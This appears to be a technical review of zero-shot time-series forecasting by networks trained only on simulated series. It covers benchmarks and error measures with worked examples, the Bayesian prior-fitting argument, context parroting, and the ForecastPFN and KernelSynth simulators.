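# Zero-Shot Forecasting of Real Time Series by Models Trained Only on Simulated Data

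## Zero-shot forecasting, benchmarks and error measures

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales or a city's hourly electricity load. Analysts have traditionally forecast a series by fitting a statistical model to it or by training a neural network on a collection of similar series. In zero-shot forecasting, a newer approach, researchers train one network, freeze its weights, and apply it to series that were absent from its training data. Most of these networks learn from large collections of real series. A smaller group learns only from artificial series, which a computer program called a simulator generates from random parameters. It is an open question whether networks in this smaller group can forecast real data, and how their accuracy compares with that of networks trained on real series.

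Interest in simulated data starts from a shortage of independent public forecasting datasets. Sikder and Pillutla (2026) observe in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* that most comparisons between models therefore rely on a few public leaderboards. Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026), who introduced the SarSim0 simulator in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, also cite licensing barriers and a bias towards certain fields and sampling rates. They consider leakage the worst problem, because the same public datasets end up in both training corpora and test sets, and a high score may then reflect memory of the test data.

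A simulator avoids these problems. SarSim0 generated about a billion distinct series during training, and none of them can be a test series because the program reads no real data. However, the network can learn about real series only through its designers' idea of what they look like.

### What a forecaster receives and returns

At forecast time, the model receives the last $\ell$ observed values of the series, called the context, and predicts the next $H$ steps, called the horizon. Two of the networks that Oreshkin and colleagues trained on SarSim0 accept up to 4,096 past values and predict 512 steps in one pass.

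Current models return quantiles for each step, because a single number would not show how uncertain the prediction is. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that the outcome should fall below with probability $\tau$. If the 0.1 quantile for tomorrow's sales is 80 and the 0.9 quantile is 130, the model assigns an 80% probability to sales between 80 and 130. The 0.5 quantile, or median, also serves as the point forecast. With $Q$ levels, the model maps $\ell$ numbers to an $H \times Q$ table.

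### The strict meaning of "zero-shot"

*Meta-learning framework with applications to zero-shot time-series forecasting* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2020) defined the task. They wanted to solve the "cold start" problem, in which an organisation that has only just begun to forecast has too little data to train its own network. So they trained a network on one collection of real series, the source, and applied it to another, the target. They required that no series in one collection be a linear transformation of a series in the other. They also let the model access target series only one at a time, because a model with access to the whole target collection could adapt to it without explicit retraining.

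The SarSim0 paper restates this more tightly:

- The source and target corpora share no entity, no segment and no time window.
- Any choice between candidate models uses held-out parts of the source corpus only.
- The frozen predictor, including its normalising constants, handles each target series separately and uses nothing but that series' context.

The 2020 version allowed some parameter adjustment, but only using the history of the series being forecast, while the 2026 version keeps all parameters fixed.

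A model trained only on simulations automatically meets the first condition, but the second is harder to meet. A designer who tries twenty simulator settings and keeps the one with the best benchmark score has used the target data to choose the model, even though no real series entered training. Everyday usage of "zero-shot" is looser. Since August 2025, the leaderboard of GIFT-Eval, a large public benchmark, has reserved the tag for models that used neither the benchmark's test data nor its training split, according to the update log in GIFT-Eval's *src/about.py*. The rule does not restrict model selection.

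### Two baselines

Seasonal Naive repeats the value from one season earlier. For monthly data with a yearly cycle, the forecast for next March is last March's figure. The M-Series benchmark sets the season length to 1 for yearly, weekly and most daily data, so in those cases the method repeats the last observation. Seasonal Naive has no parameters to estimate, and nearly every score in this field is an error relative to it.

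AutoARIMA is a much stronger competitor. It selects and fits a model from the SARIMA family to each series separately. The core of that family expresses the current value as a weighted sum of past values and past random shocks:

$$y_t = \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q}.$$

The "I" in the name (for "integrated") means that the equation may apply to differences between successive values, which lets the model handle trends. The "S" (for "seasonal") adds terms lagged by whole seasons. Seasonal Naive, the random walk and several forms of exponential smoothing are special cases of this model.

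AutoARIMA learns nothing from other series and fits new parameters to each one, so whether it counts as zero-shot depends on the definition. The SarSim0 paper describes it as one of the strongest zero-shot baselines in the text but marks it as not zero-shot in the results table. The table follows the frozen-weights definition, which is more useful here. Refitting also takes time. In the paper's runs, AutoARIMA needed 420 minutes, compared with 45 to 52 minutes for the frozen networks trained on SarSim0.

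### Error measures, with a worked example

Suppose a shop has a slow half and a busy half each year, so the season length is $m = 2$. Its half-yearly sales so far are 10, 21, 12 and 25. A model forecasts sales for the next two half-years at three quantile levels, and we then observe the actual sales.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 quantile | 12 | 21 |
| Median | 15 | 26 |
| 0.9 quantile | 19 | 29 |
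| Seasonal Naive | 12 | 25 |
| Outcome | 16 | 24 |

Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores one quantile $\hat y$ against one outcome $y$:

$$\rho_\tau(y,\hat y) = \tau\,\max(y-\hat y,\,0) + (1-\tau)\,\max(\hat y - y,\,0).$$

At level 0.9, a forecast one unit too low has a loss of 0.9 and a forecast one unit too high has a loss of only 0.1, so the average loss is lowest when the outcome exceeds the forecast a tenth of the time. In step 1, the outcome is 4 above the 0.1 quantile, 1 above the median and 3 below the 0.9 quantile. The three losses are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. In step 2, they are 0.3, 1.0 and 0.5, which add up to 1.8.

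The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to the whole predicted distribution. It is twice the integral of the quantile loss over all levels, and in practice twice the average over the levels available:

$$\text{CRPS} = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau(y,\hat y^{(\tau)})\,d\tau \;\approx\; \frac{2}{Q}\sum_{\tau}\rho_\tau(y,\hat y^{(\tau)}).$$

That gives $2 \times 1.2/3 = 0.8$ for step 1 and $2 \times 1.8/3 = 1.2$ for step 2. Three levels approximate the CRPS only crudely; the benchmarks use nine, from 0.1 to 0.9. Dividing the summed CRPS by the summed absolute values of the outcomes removes the units and here gives $2.0/40 = 0.05$. This scaled quantity appears in papers as sCRPS, weighted quantile loss or simply CRPS.

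A point forecast, whose quantiles are all equal, has a CRPS equal to its absolute error. Treated as a point forecast, Seasonal Naive has CRPS values of 4 and 1 in the example, and the model's CRPS relative to it is $2/5 = 0.4$.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) judges the point forecast alone. The usual version divides the forecast's mean absolute error by the mean seasonal difference in the history:

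$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

The median forecasts miss by 1 and 2, a mean error of 1.5. The seasonal differences in the history are 2 (from 10 to 12) and 4 (from 21 to 25), a mean of 3. MASE is therefore 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. *TAFSUT* (Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues, 2026) computes MASE this way, as do most other papers. Its forecaster uses only simulated series in the first stage of training.

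In the SarSim0 paper, the denominator of MASE is instead the error of Seasonal Naive over the forecast period. In the example those errors are 4 and 1, with a mean of 2.5, so MASE is 0.6. The SarSim0 formula also adds up the errors of all series before dividing, so series with large values dominate, whereas the usual version scales each series by its own past before averaging.

Part of the discrepancy disappears when a benchmark divides a model's MASE by Seasonal Naive's. In the example, Seasonal Naive scores $2.5/3 \approx 0.83$ on the usual definition, and $0.5/0.83$ is again 0.6. After this division, the two versions always agree for one series and one forecast window, but they generally do not for a dataset with many series. Oreshkin and colleagues report applying the same division to their GIFT-Eval results, which would be redundant under their own formula because Seasonal Naive scores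 exactly 1 there. They do not specify which formula produced those results, so comparing their MASE figures with other people's requires some caution.

### The three benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of real series.

| | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | M-Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 97 configurations | 100 tasks | 4 competition datasets |
| Fields | seven, from energy to web traffic | seven, with energy, cloud computing and retail largest | mainly economic, financial and demographic, plus tourism |
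| Sampling | every 10 seconds to yearly | every minute to yearly | hourly to yearly |
| Measures | MASE, CRPS | MASE, scaled quantile loss | MASE, sCRPS |
| Combination | geometric mean of ratios to Seasonal Naive | the same, reported as skill | average weighted by dataset size |

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) contains about 144,000 series with 177 million data points. Each configuration is one dataset at one sampling frequency and one horizon. Many datasets have a short horizon and two others 10 and 15 times as long, and the longest horizon is 900 steps. The last tenth of each dataset is the test set, which the model forecasts in consecutive, non-overlapping windows.

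The number of datasets in the benchmark differs between publications. The original paper gives 23, the leaderboard's introduction 24, Sikder and Pillutla 28, and the fev-bench paper 55, counting each dataset once per sampling frequency. The number of configurations is the same in all four, but the configurations are far from independent because four of the 28 datasets contribute eight each.

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) drew the 100 tasks in *fev-bench* from 96 datasets and avoided reusing a dataset at several horizons. The benchmark's distinguishing feature is that 46 of the tasks include covariates, which are outside information such as prices, promotions or weather. A model that uses only the past values of the target series is at a disadvantage on these tasks. Withholding covariates from Chronos-2, a leading pretrained forecaster, lowered its skill from 47.0% to 40.9% on the 42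 tasks with time-varying covariates.

fev-bench uses scaled quantile loss instead of CRPS. This measure averages doubled quantile losses over quantile levels and time steps, and divides by the same historical seasonal difference as MASE. In the shop example, it equals $1.0/3 \approx 0.33$.

Oreshkin and colleagues use the name M-Series for four older forecasting competitions: M1 with 1,001 series, M3 with 3,003, M4 with 100,000 and Tourism with 1,311. Many of the series are short, and horizons run from 4 to 48 steps. When averaging results, they weight each dataset by its size. If size means the number of series, M4 gets about 95% of the weight. M4 is also part of GIFT-Eval, so the two benchmarks overlap, though its weight there is small because GIFT-Eval counts every configuration equally.

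GIFT-Eval and fev-bench share a scoring rule. For each configuration or task $r$, one divides the model's error $E_r$ by Seasonal Naive's error $B_r$ and takes the geometric mean over all $R$ of them:

$$G = \exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ln\frac{E_r}{B_r}\right).$$

A value of 0.70 means the model's errors are 30% below Seasonal Naive's on this geometric mean. *It's TIME* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark that also uses the geometric mean, gives the usual argument for it. A model with half the baseline's error on one task and double on another scores 1, whereas an arithmetic mean would give 1.25. A very large error on one dataset also raises the geometric mean less than it would raise an arithmetic mean. fev-bench reports the skill score $1 - G$, for which higher is better, and clips each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 before averaging.

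### When two scores are comparable

The meaning of "normalised score on GIFT-Eval" has changed over time. Aksu and colleagues scored point forecasts by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and ranked models by their average place on CRPS. The maintainers later switched to MASE and to aggregating results by geometric mean, according to the revision note in GIFT-Eval's *src/utils.py*. On 24 July 2025 they corrected the scores of Seasonal Naive. Few rankings changed, but normalised scores are divided by Seasonal Naive's, so those computed before and after the correction may differ. As of September 2026, the scoring, described in *$t_0$* (2026), uses historically scaled MASE, divides each configuration's score by Seasonal Naive's, and takes the geometric mean over all 97 configurations.

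Some papers also use the same benchmark name for a different selection of data. The *Cisco Time Series Model Technical Report* (2025) excludes datasets on which a predecessor model had trained, caps the horizon at 128 steps and uses a shifted geometric mean. Those choices suit the report's own comparison, but its results are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

Models also differ in context length, which leaderboards do not record. Sikder and Pillutla ran four openly available pretrained models on 70 GIFT-Eval configurations, once with each model's documented context and once with only 512 past values. The shorter context raised the error of two models by 15.3% and of a third by 6.2%, but they could not establish an effect for the fourth. The errors of the leaderboard's top ten models span 11.8% on the same configurations, so an unreported setting can matter as much as the choice between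 leading models. Shchur and colleagues warn that software can also change scores, because a new version of the data library pandas may infer a different season length for a dataset, which changes its MASE.

GIFT-Eval orders its entries by average rank, which needs even more care than scores because it depends on which other models have been submitted. In the week to 7 September 2026, three new submissions from unrelated organisations reversed the order of three existing entries that nobody had rerun. Sikder and Pillutla estimate that the benchmark's 28 datasets can reliably detect a difference of 6.8 rank places, while neighbours in the top ten are typically 0.91 apart. An entry's geometric mean does not change when other models are submitted, but it is calculated from the same 28 datasets.

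Comparing two GIFT-Eval figures therefore requires checking that they use the same measure, Seasonal Naive values, set of configurations and context length. A quick test is to find a model that appears in both source tables and see whether its scores agree. A more thorough approach is to recompute the figures from the leaderboard's public files, which contain every entry's error on every configuration. For example, *TW3Cast* (2026) downloaded all 129 complete entries on 14 September 2026, recomputed the ranks under one rule, and gave that date with every position it reported.

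## Why training on simulated series can work

The usual argument for training on simulations is Bayesian. Because a simulator draws its parameters at random, it defines a probability distribution over series, called the prior. In principle, one could use the beginning of a series to infer which parameters probably produced it and forecast from those, but the calculation is rarely feasible. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) showed that a neural network can learn to approximate this calculation from simulated examples alone, and they called such a network a prior-data fitted network (PFN).

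### What the network learns to approximate

Write $c$ for the context, $f$ for the future values and $z$ for the simulator's parameters, such as the slope of a trend or the length of a season. If the prior is right, the best possible forecast is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(f\mid c)=\int p(f\mid c,z)\;p(z\mid c)\;dz .$$

- $p(f\mid c,z)$ is the forecast one would make if one knew that the parameters $z$ had produced the series.
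- $p(z\mid c)$, the posterior, is the probability of those parameters given the context. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to $p(c\mid z)\,p(z)$, the probability that $z$ would produce this context times the probability that the simulator draws $z$.
- The integral averages the forecasts over all parameter settings, using the posterior as weights.

Nobody evaluates this integral during training. The program draws $z$, generates a series, splits it into $c$ and $f$, and gives the network only $c$. The network, with weights $w$, returns a distribution $q_w(f\mid c)$ and incurs the loss $-\log q_w(f\mid c)$, which is small when it assigned high probability to what actually followed. Averaged over everything the simulator can produce, the loss is

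$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_w(f\mid c)\right]=\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{H}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\big)\right]+\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q_w(\cdot\mid c)\big)\right].$$

The entropy term $\mathrm{H}$ measures how unpredictable the simulated series are, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the network's distribution is from the posterior predictive distribution, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Lowering the loss therefore moves the network's distribution closer to this Bayesian distribution.

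Müller and colleagues proved this for tables of data points, but the same reasoning applies to any joint distribution of contexts and futures, including time series. It also applies to quantile loss, so a network that minimises this loss at level 0.9 approximates the 0.9 quantile of the posterior predictive distribution separately for each future time step.

In a test on Gaussian processes, a family of random functions for which the exact answer has a formula, the network's means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the settings of the Gaussian process were also random, no formula was available. The network then came closer to the right answer than two standard approximation methods and ran more than 200 times faster.

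### A prior with two models

Suppose a simulator contains only two models and picks each half the time. The noise model is $y_t=\varepsilon_t$, and the persistent model is $y_t=0.9\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$. The shocks $\varepsilon_t$ are normal with variance 1. Both models draw the first value from the same distribution, so it gives no evidence about which model generated the series. The context is 2.0, 1.8.

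| | Noise model | Persistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected second value, given 2.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Probability density of the observed 1.8 | 0.079 | 0.399 |
| Posterior weight | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Expected third value | 0 | 1.62 |

The posterior weights are the densities divided by their sum, because the prior weights are equal. The forecast mean is $0.83\times1.62+0.17\times0\approx1.35$. The forecast variance is 1.36, larger than either model's variance of 1, because it also includes uncertainty about which model applies.

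A network reaches the same answer without explicitly calculating the weights. Suppose we simulate many millions of series and keep those that start very close to 2.0 and 1.8. About 83% of them come from the persistent model, and the third values of all the series we kept average 1.35. Outputting 1.35 minimizes the squared error on these series, so a network trained on squared error learns to output it. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a comparable test on a different estimation problem, with a prior that put equal weight on a small number of distributions. The trained transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator.

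### When the prior excludes the truth

Now let the real series follow $y_t=-0.5\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, so that high values tend to precede low ones. Neither model in the simulator behaves like this.

After 2.0 and 1.8, the correct forecast mean is −0.9, and the Bayesian forecast of 1.35 is worse than guessing zero. But the true process rarely produces such a context. A more typical one is 2.0, −1.0, after which the weight of the persistent model falls to 0.03 and the forecast mean is −0.03, while the correct value is 0.5.

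More data does not help, because each further observation multiplies the odds in favour of the noise model by about 3 on average. After ten observations, the odds are typically near 90,000 to 1. The forecast settles at a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, whatever the last value was. Its mean squared error is 1.33, compared with 1 for the correct model, and its 80% intervals contain only 73% of outcomes. The noise model still gets almost all the posterior probability, because that probability only reflects how the models in the prior compare with each other.

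A prior that includes a model close to the real process is nearly as good as one that includes the process itself. If the simulator also contained a model with coefficient −0.4, the posterior would concentrate on that model and the mean squared error would be 1.013. This is why a simulator does not need to reproduce real processes exactly, and why designers try to make their priors broad.

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, proved the general version for data with complicated dependence over time. Under his assumptions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose divergence from the true process grows most slowly per observation. In the example, these rates are 0.17 for the noise model and 1.31 for the persistent one. These demanding assumptions must rule out hypotheses that fit the past perfectly and fail afterwards, such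 as one predicting that the observed stretch will repeat forever. They also constrain the prior and the real process together, and Shalizi doubts that conditions on the prior alone could guarantee convergence when every hypothesis is wrong. A simulator's designer cannot check such conditions for real series when the true process is unknown.

### The conditions for transfer

The argument needs a prior that covers the real series or something close to them, a context that is informative, and a network that has learned the posterior predictive distribution well. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, derived an error formula with terms for each of these. They compare the network's log loss on real tasks with that of an oracle that knows the true distribution behind each task:

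$$\text{excess loss}=\text{coverage}+\lambda\,(\text{amortisation}+\text{context}+\text{transport})+(1-\lambda)\,\text{off-support}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of real tasks that the prior can generate. Three of the terms concern the prior. Coverage is zero only if the prior can generate every real task. Transport is positive when real tasks are concentrated where the network performs poorly. On tasks that the prior cannot generate, the off-support term compares the network with the closest task that the prior can generate. This term can be negative, since a network may generalise beyond its prior. Hülskamp and colleagues say that quantifying these terms is still an open problem. This is a serious gap for forecasting because no simulator contains the exact process behind, for example, a shop's sales. On a strict reading, $\lambda$ could therefore be close to zero for real series, and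 the unmeasured terms would then make up most of the error.

The context term is the error that limited data causes even in exact Bayesian forecasts. In the two-model example, a 17% chance of pure noise remains after two values, and only further observations can reduce it. Similarly, three months of daily sales contain almost no evidence about a yearly cycle, so the forecast for next winter comes mostly from the prior.

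Amortisation error is the network's remaining distance from the posterior predictive distribution, and it is the only part of the error that more or better training on the same prior can reduce. It appears to be small. Hülskamp and colleagues compared a network with a near-exact answer from long sampling runs and found only a slight gap, mainly at dataset sizes that were rare in training. But independently trained networks still disagreed on some predictions for real tables. With the most training data, the disagreement rate was 7.6% for one architecture and 3.7% for another. Averaging several networks improved the predictions. The authors suspect that the prior rarely generates the kinds of cases on which networks disagreed.

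### What theory leaves open

Nagler (2023) proved in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that, even if the true distribution lies outside the prior, the posterior predictive distribution converges to the best approximation in the prior as the dataset grows. The result holds if that approximation is unique, its divergence from the truth is finite, and the prior is not too spread out over complex alternatives. The theorem covers classification with independent observations, which excludes time series. Nagler also points out that it applies to the ideal Bayesian posterior and not to the trained network, because nothing forces a network to behave like any posterior on datasets larger than those it was trained on.

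He tested this with TabPFN, a network for classifying tables that had trained on at most about 1,000 rows. Its variance kept falling as he supplied more rows, but its bias stopped falling at around 1,000. Limiting the network to the rows most similar to the query reduced the bias further but slightly increased the variance. A forecaster that receives a longer context than it saw in training may have the same problem.

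A mixture of generators can cause a subtler failure. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) studies priors in which the distribution of a table's input columns is linked to the rule that produces its labels. Mixing two generators usually creates such a link. If the true process lies outside the prior, the posterior may then give more weight to a generator because its inputs resemble the real ones, even though another generator in the prior predicts the labels better. The resulting loss can be arbitrarily large, and more data does not remove it. Time series have no separate input columns, but a similar problem arises at long horizons. The posterior gives more weight to parameters that predict the context well one step at a time. If all the parameters in the prior are wrong, those that best predict one step ahead may give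 a poor forecast 500 steps ahead.

Real networks can also do better than the exact Bayesian answer on problems outside the prior. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes transformers trained on a fixed list of regression problems. With up to about 64 problems on the list, the network matched the Bayesian answer for that list and could not solve new problems. With a large enough list, it also solved new problems, by departing from the Bayesian answer. The equivalent in the forecasting example would be a network that estimates the coefficient from the context instead of choosing between 0 and 0.9. The experiment shows that such generalisation is possible, but no theorem establishes when a forecaster trained on a given simulator will achieve it.

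### Copying from the context

A rival explanation of zero-shot forecasting does without the posterior. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, found that pretrained models often predict a chaotic system by locating an earlier stretch of the context that resembles the latest values and repeating what came next. They call this context parroting. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, then wrote the strategy down as an algorithm with no training at all and ran it against the pretrained models:

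1. Take the last $D$ values of the context.
2. Find the earlier window of $D$ values with the smallest Euclidean distance to them, ignoring windows too close to the end.
3. Copy everything that followed that window, and repeat the copy until it fills the horizon.

If the context is 1, 3, 2, 1, 3 and $D=2$, the final pair matches the opening pair, so the forecast repeats 2, 1, 3. The copied stretch always runs to the end of the context, so parroting is Seasonal Naive with a season length that the algorithm computes from the data.

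The main test used 135 simulated chaotic systems, such as the Lorenz equations. Each method received 512 past values and forecast the next 300 steps. The test compared parroting with five models pretrained largely on real series (Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE and Moirai) and with DynaMix, which was trained on chaotic systems. Parroting had the lowest forecast error and best reproduced the long-run distribution of values, using about a millionth of the computation that Chronos needed. Forecasts from several of the pretrained models wrongly flattened towards the mean.

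Zhang and Gilpin also tried four more complex systems, two measured in the real world and two simulated. The table gives the mean absolute error at 50 steps.

| | Heart recordings (ECG) | Electronic circuits | Turbulent flow (simulated) | Coupled oscillators (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parroting | 0.624 | 0.083 | 0.403 | 0.004 |
| Chronos | 0.873 | 0.111 | 0.431 | 0.072 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.752 | 0.349 | 0.567 | 0.961 |
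| TimesFM | 0.723 | 0.196 | 0.510 | 0.624 |
| Time-MoE | 0.799 | 0.206 | 0.394 | 0.070 |
| Moirai | 0.684 | 0.213 | 0.382 | 0.004 |
| DynaMix | 0.777 | 0.425 | 0.505 | 0.076 |

Parroting clearly leads on the circuits. Its lead on the heart recordings is less certain, because the errors vary widely between recordings and Moirai has a lower squared error there (0.851 against 0.916).

Chaotic systems without noise suit copying because they keep returning close to earlier states, and a longer context contains closer matches. Zhang and Gilpin show that the one-step error should shrink as $L^{-1/d}$, where $L$ is the context length and $d$ is the fractal dimension of the set of states that the system visits. Halving the error takes 4 times as much context when $d=2$ and 16 times as much when $d=4$. Chronos was more accurate than parroting when contexts were short, which suggests to Zhang and Gilpin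 that it can also forecast in other ways, such as by continuing a local trend.

Noise also reduces parroting's advantage. With almost no noise, parroting stayed close to the true path for 2.17 Lyapunov times (the time scale on which errors grow in a chaotic system), compared with 1.68 for Chronos and 1.07 for TimesFM. With 10% noise, the figures were 1.04, 0.89 and 0.89. The advantage shrinks because copying the last cycle also copies its noise. If a series is a fixed seasonal pattern plus independent normal noise, averaging ten past cycles gives errors about 26% smaller than copying the last one.

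### Whether copying explains transfer from simulation

Copying probably explains part of why this training works. If a network learns from artificial seasonal series to copy the previous cycle, it can do the same on a real series with a stable cycle, even if the simulated shapes were unrealistic. Zhang and Gilpin call this copying parroting and compare it to induction heads, which are circuits in language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. They suggest that this similarity is why models trained on text can forecast time series at all.

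For such series, the two explanations are compatible. If the prior contains noise-free cycles of any shape, the posterior predictive distribution repeats the last cycle, and the network computes it by copying. Zhang and Gilpin also show that a softer version of parroting, which averages over many earlier stretches and gives closer matches more weight, has the form of a simplified attention layer, the main component of a transformer. A transformer could therefore learn from its training data how much to copy and how much to average.

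Not all pretrained forecasters copy, though. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) attributes copying to Chronos, which converts values into discrete tokens, and contrasts Chronos with Chronos-Bolt and other models that take continuous inputs. It also gives a case where copying makes the forecast wrong. When a wave grows and then shrinks, its latest values resemble the beginning of the series, and a model that copies from there predicts growth.

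Zhang and Gilpin did not test a general-purpose forecaster trained only on simulations. DynaMix comes closest, but it was trained on chaotic systems, not on the trends, seasons and noise of business data. Their results show that copying is enough for strongly recurrent systems with a long, clean context. The results provide little evidence about short yearly series with a trend, which have no cycle to copy and whose next value may lie outside the range of the context. Zhang and Gilpin acknowledge that parroting assumes a stationary process, one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and leave extending it to other series for future work.

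The benchmarks partly control for copying, since a model that only repeated the last season would score exactly 1 on GIFT-Eval. To score lower, it has to find a better cycle length than the benchmark's, average out noise, follow a trend or use some other regularity it learned in training.

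## Three simulators and how they generate series

The simulator determines which patterns a network sees during training. ForecastPFN, KernelSynth and SarSim0 each use a single procedure to generate series. ForecastPFN multiplies a few fixed curves together and then perturbs each value independently. KernelSynth draws a whole series at once from a randomly chosen Gaussian process. SarSim0 computes each value from earlier values and random shocks, as in the SARIMA equation.

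### ForecastPFN: a product of curves

Dooley, Khurana and colleagues (2023), in *ForecastPFN*, presented the first zero-shot forecaster trained only on simulated series. Their generator multiplies a trend, a seasonal pattern and a noise term:

$$y_t=\text{trend}(t)\cdot\text{seasonal}(t)\cdot z_t,\qquad \text{trend}(t)=(1+m_{\text{lin}}\,t+c_{\text{lin}})\;m_{\text{exp}}\,c_{\text{exp}}^{\,t}.$$

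The trend is a straight line multiplied by an exponential curve. The daily growth factor $c_{\text{exp}}$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.005. If the factor is one standard deviation above the mean, the exponential part of a daily series grows 2.7-fold over 200 days. The factor $m_{\text{exp}}$ scales the whole series and can turn it upside down.

The seasonal pattern is itself a product of a weekly, a monthly and a yearly factor. Each has the form

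$$1+m_{\text{cycle}}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(a_j\sin\frac{2\pi jt}{n}+b_j\cos\frac{2\pi jt}{n}\right),$$

where the cycle lasts $n$ steps and $J$ is half of $n$, rounded down. The sum builds a repeating shape out of sine waves. For a week it has three frequencies and six coefficients, which is enough to give every weekday its own level. The random coefficients tend to be smaller at higher frequencies, which favours smooth shapes. The generator rescales them so that their squares add up to 1, and the amplitude $m_{\text{cycle}}$ then sets the strength of the cycle. Its range depends on the sampling frequency:

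| Simulated series | Weekly amplitude | Monthly amplitude | Yearly amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | none |
| Weekly | none | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Monthly | none | none | 0 to 0.5 |

The noise comes from a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter $k$ moves it between something close to a normal distribution and an exponential one:

$$z_t=1+m_{\text{noise}}\,(w_t-\bar w),\qquad w_t\sim\text{Weibull}(1,k),\qquad \bar w=(\ln 2)^{1/k}.$$

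If the trend is 200, the weekday factor is 1.3, the day-of-month factor is 0.9 and the noise is 1.05, the simulated value is about 246. Dooley and colleagues multiply by the noise because additive noise of a fixed size would dominate a series while its trend is low and become negligible once the trend has grown.

They also train on noise-free targets. The network's input is noisy, but the loss compares its forecast with $\text{trend}(t)\cdot\text{seasonal}(t)$ instead of with $y_t$. The noise is independent from one step to the next, so no forecaster could predict it, and leaving it in the target only makes the training signal more erratic. On held-out simulated series, the mean squared error was 22.7 with noise-free targets and 33.1 with noisy ones. This method requires simulated data, because the noise-free curve behind a real series is unknown.

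ForecastPFN returns only point forecasts. A network trained to return quantiles on the same noise-free targets would produce intervals that are too narrow, because they would reflect uncertainty about the curve but not the scatter of outcomes around it. Dooley and colleagues also describe the noise as having an expected value of 1, but $(\ln 2)^{1/k}$ is the median of the Weibull distribution, so the noise has a median of 1. With $k=1$, its mean is $1+0.31\,m_{\text{noise}}$. A network trained on the noise-free curve therefore learns to predict the median outcome, which underestimates the mean when the noise is skewed this way.

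The recipe covers trends and calendar cycles well but little else. Dooley and colleagues expect poor forecasts for unusual periods such as 41, 89 or 97 steps. The recipe also omits the daily cycle of hourly data and the yearly cycle of daily data. More fundamentally, once the parameters are fixed, values scatter around a predetermined curve, and a high value today has no effect on tomorrow's, unlike in exchange rates and many sales series.

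### KernelSynth: random sums and products of kernels

*Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) introduced KernelSynth to supplement real data, which made up nine tenths of the main models' training data. KernelSynth uses Gaussian processes, in which the values at any set of times follow a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel, $\kappa(t,t')$, gives the covariance between the values at $t$ and $t'$. Where the kernel is large, the two values tend to be similar.

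An earlier program, the Automatic Statistician, searched for the combination of kernels that best explains a given series. KernelSynth reverses this and combines kernels at random to produce a series:

1. Draw a number of kernels between 1 and 5.
2. Draw that many kernels from a fixed bank, allowing repeats.
3. Combine them from left to right, choosing addition or multiplication at random each time.
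4. Draw 1,024 values from the Gaussian process that has mean zero and the resulting kernel.

| Kernel | Formula | A draw from it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $1$ | a flat line at a random height |
| White noise | $\sigma$ if $t=t'$, otherwise $0$ | independent values |
| Linear | $\sigma^2+t\,t'$ | a straight line with random height and slope |
| Radial basis function (RBF) | $\exp\!\left(-(t-t')^2/2\ell^2\right)$ | a smooth, wandering curve |
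| Rational quadratic | $\left(1+(t-t')^2/2\alpha\right)^{-\alpha}$ | a smooth curve with movements on several scales |
| Periodic | $\exp\!\left(-2\sin^2(\pi\lvert t-t'\rvert/p)\right)$ | a random shape that repeats every $p$ |

Most kernels come with several settings, so the bank has 31 entries. Nineteen are periodic, with cycles from 4 to 730 steps, including 24 for a day of hourly data and 168 for a week. If all entries are equally likely, 87% of the kernel combinations include at least one periodic kernel.

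Adding a linear and a periodic kernel gives a trend plus a cycle of constant size. Multiplying them gives a cycle whose size changes along the series. Multiplying a periodic kernel by an RBF kernel gives a cycle whose shape slowly drifts. For example, with a 12-step cycle and $\ell=0.1$, on a time axis that runs from 0 to 1 over the whole series, the correlation is 0.99 between values one cycle apart and 0.50 between values ten cycles apart. If the last step multiplies the combined kernel by a white-noise kernel, all correlation between different times disappears and the series is pure noise.

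Step 4 is the most computationally demanding. The program fills a matrix $K$ with the covariances between all pairs of time steps, which takes about a million entries for 1,024 steps. It then finds a matrix $A$ with $AA^{\top}=K$ and multiplies $A$ by a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The product has exactly the required covariances. Memory grows with the square of the series length and, for long series, computation grows with the cube, so doubling the length takes four times the memory and about eight times the computation.

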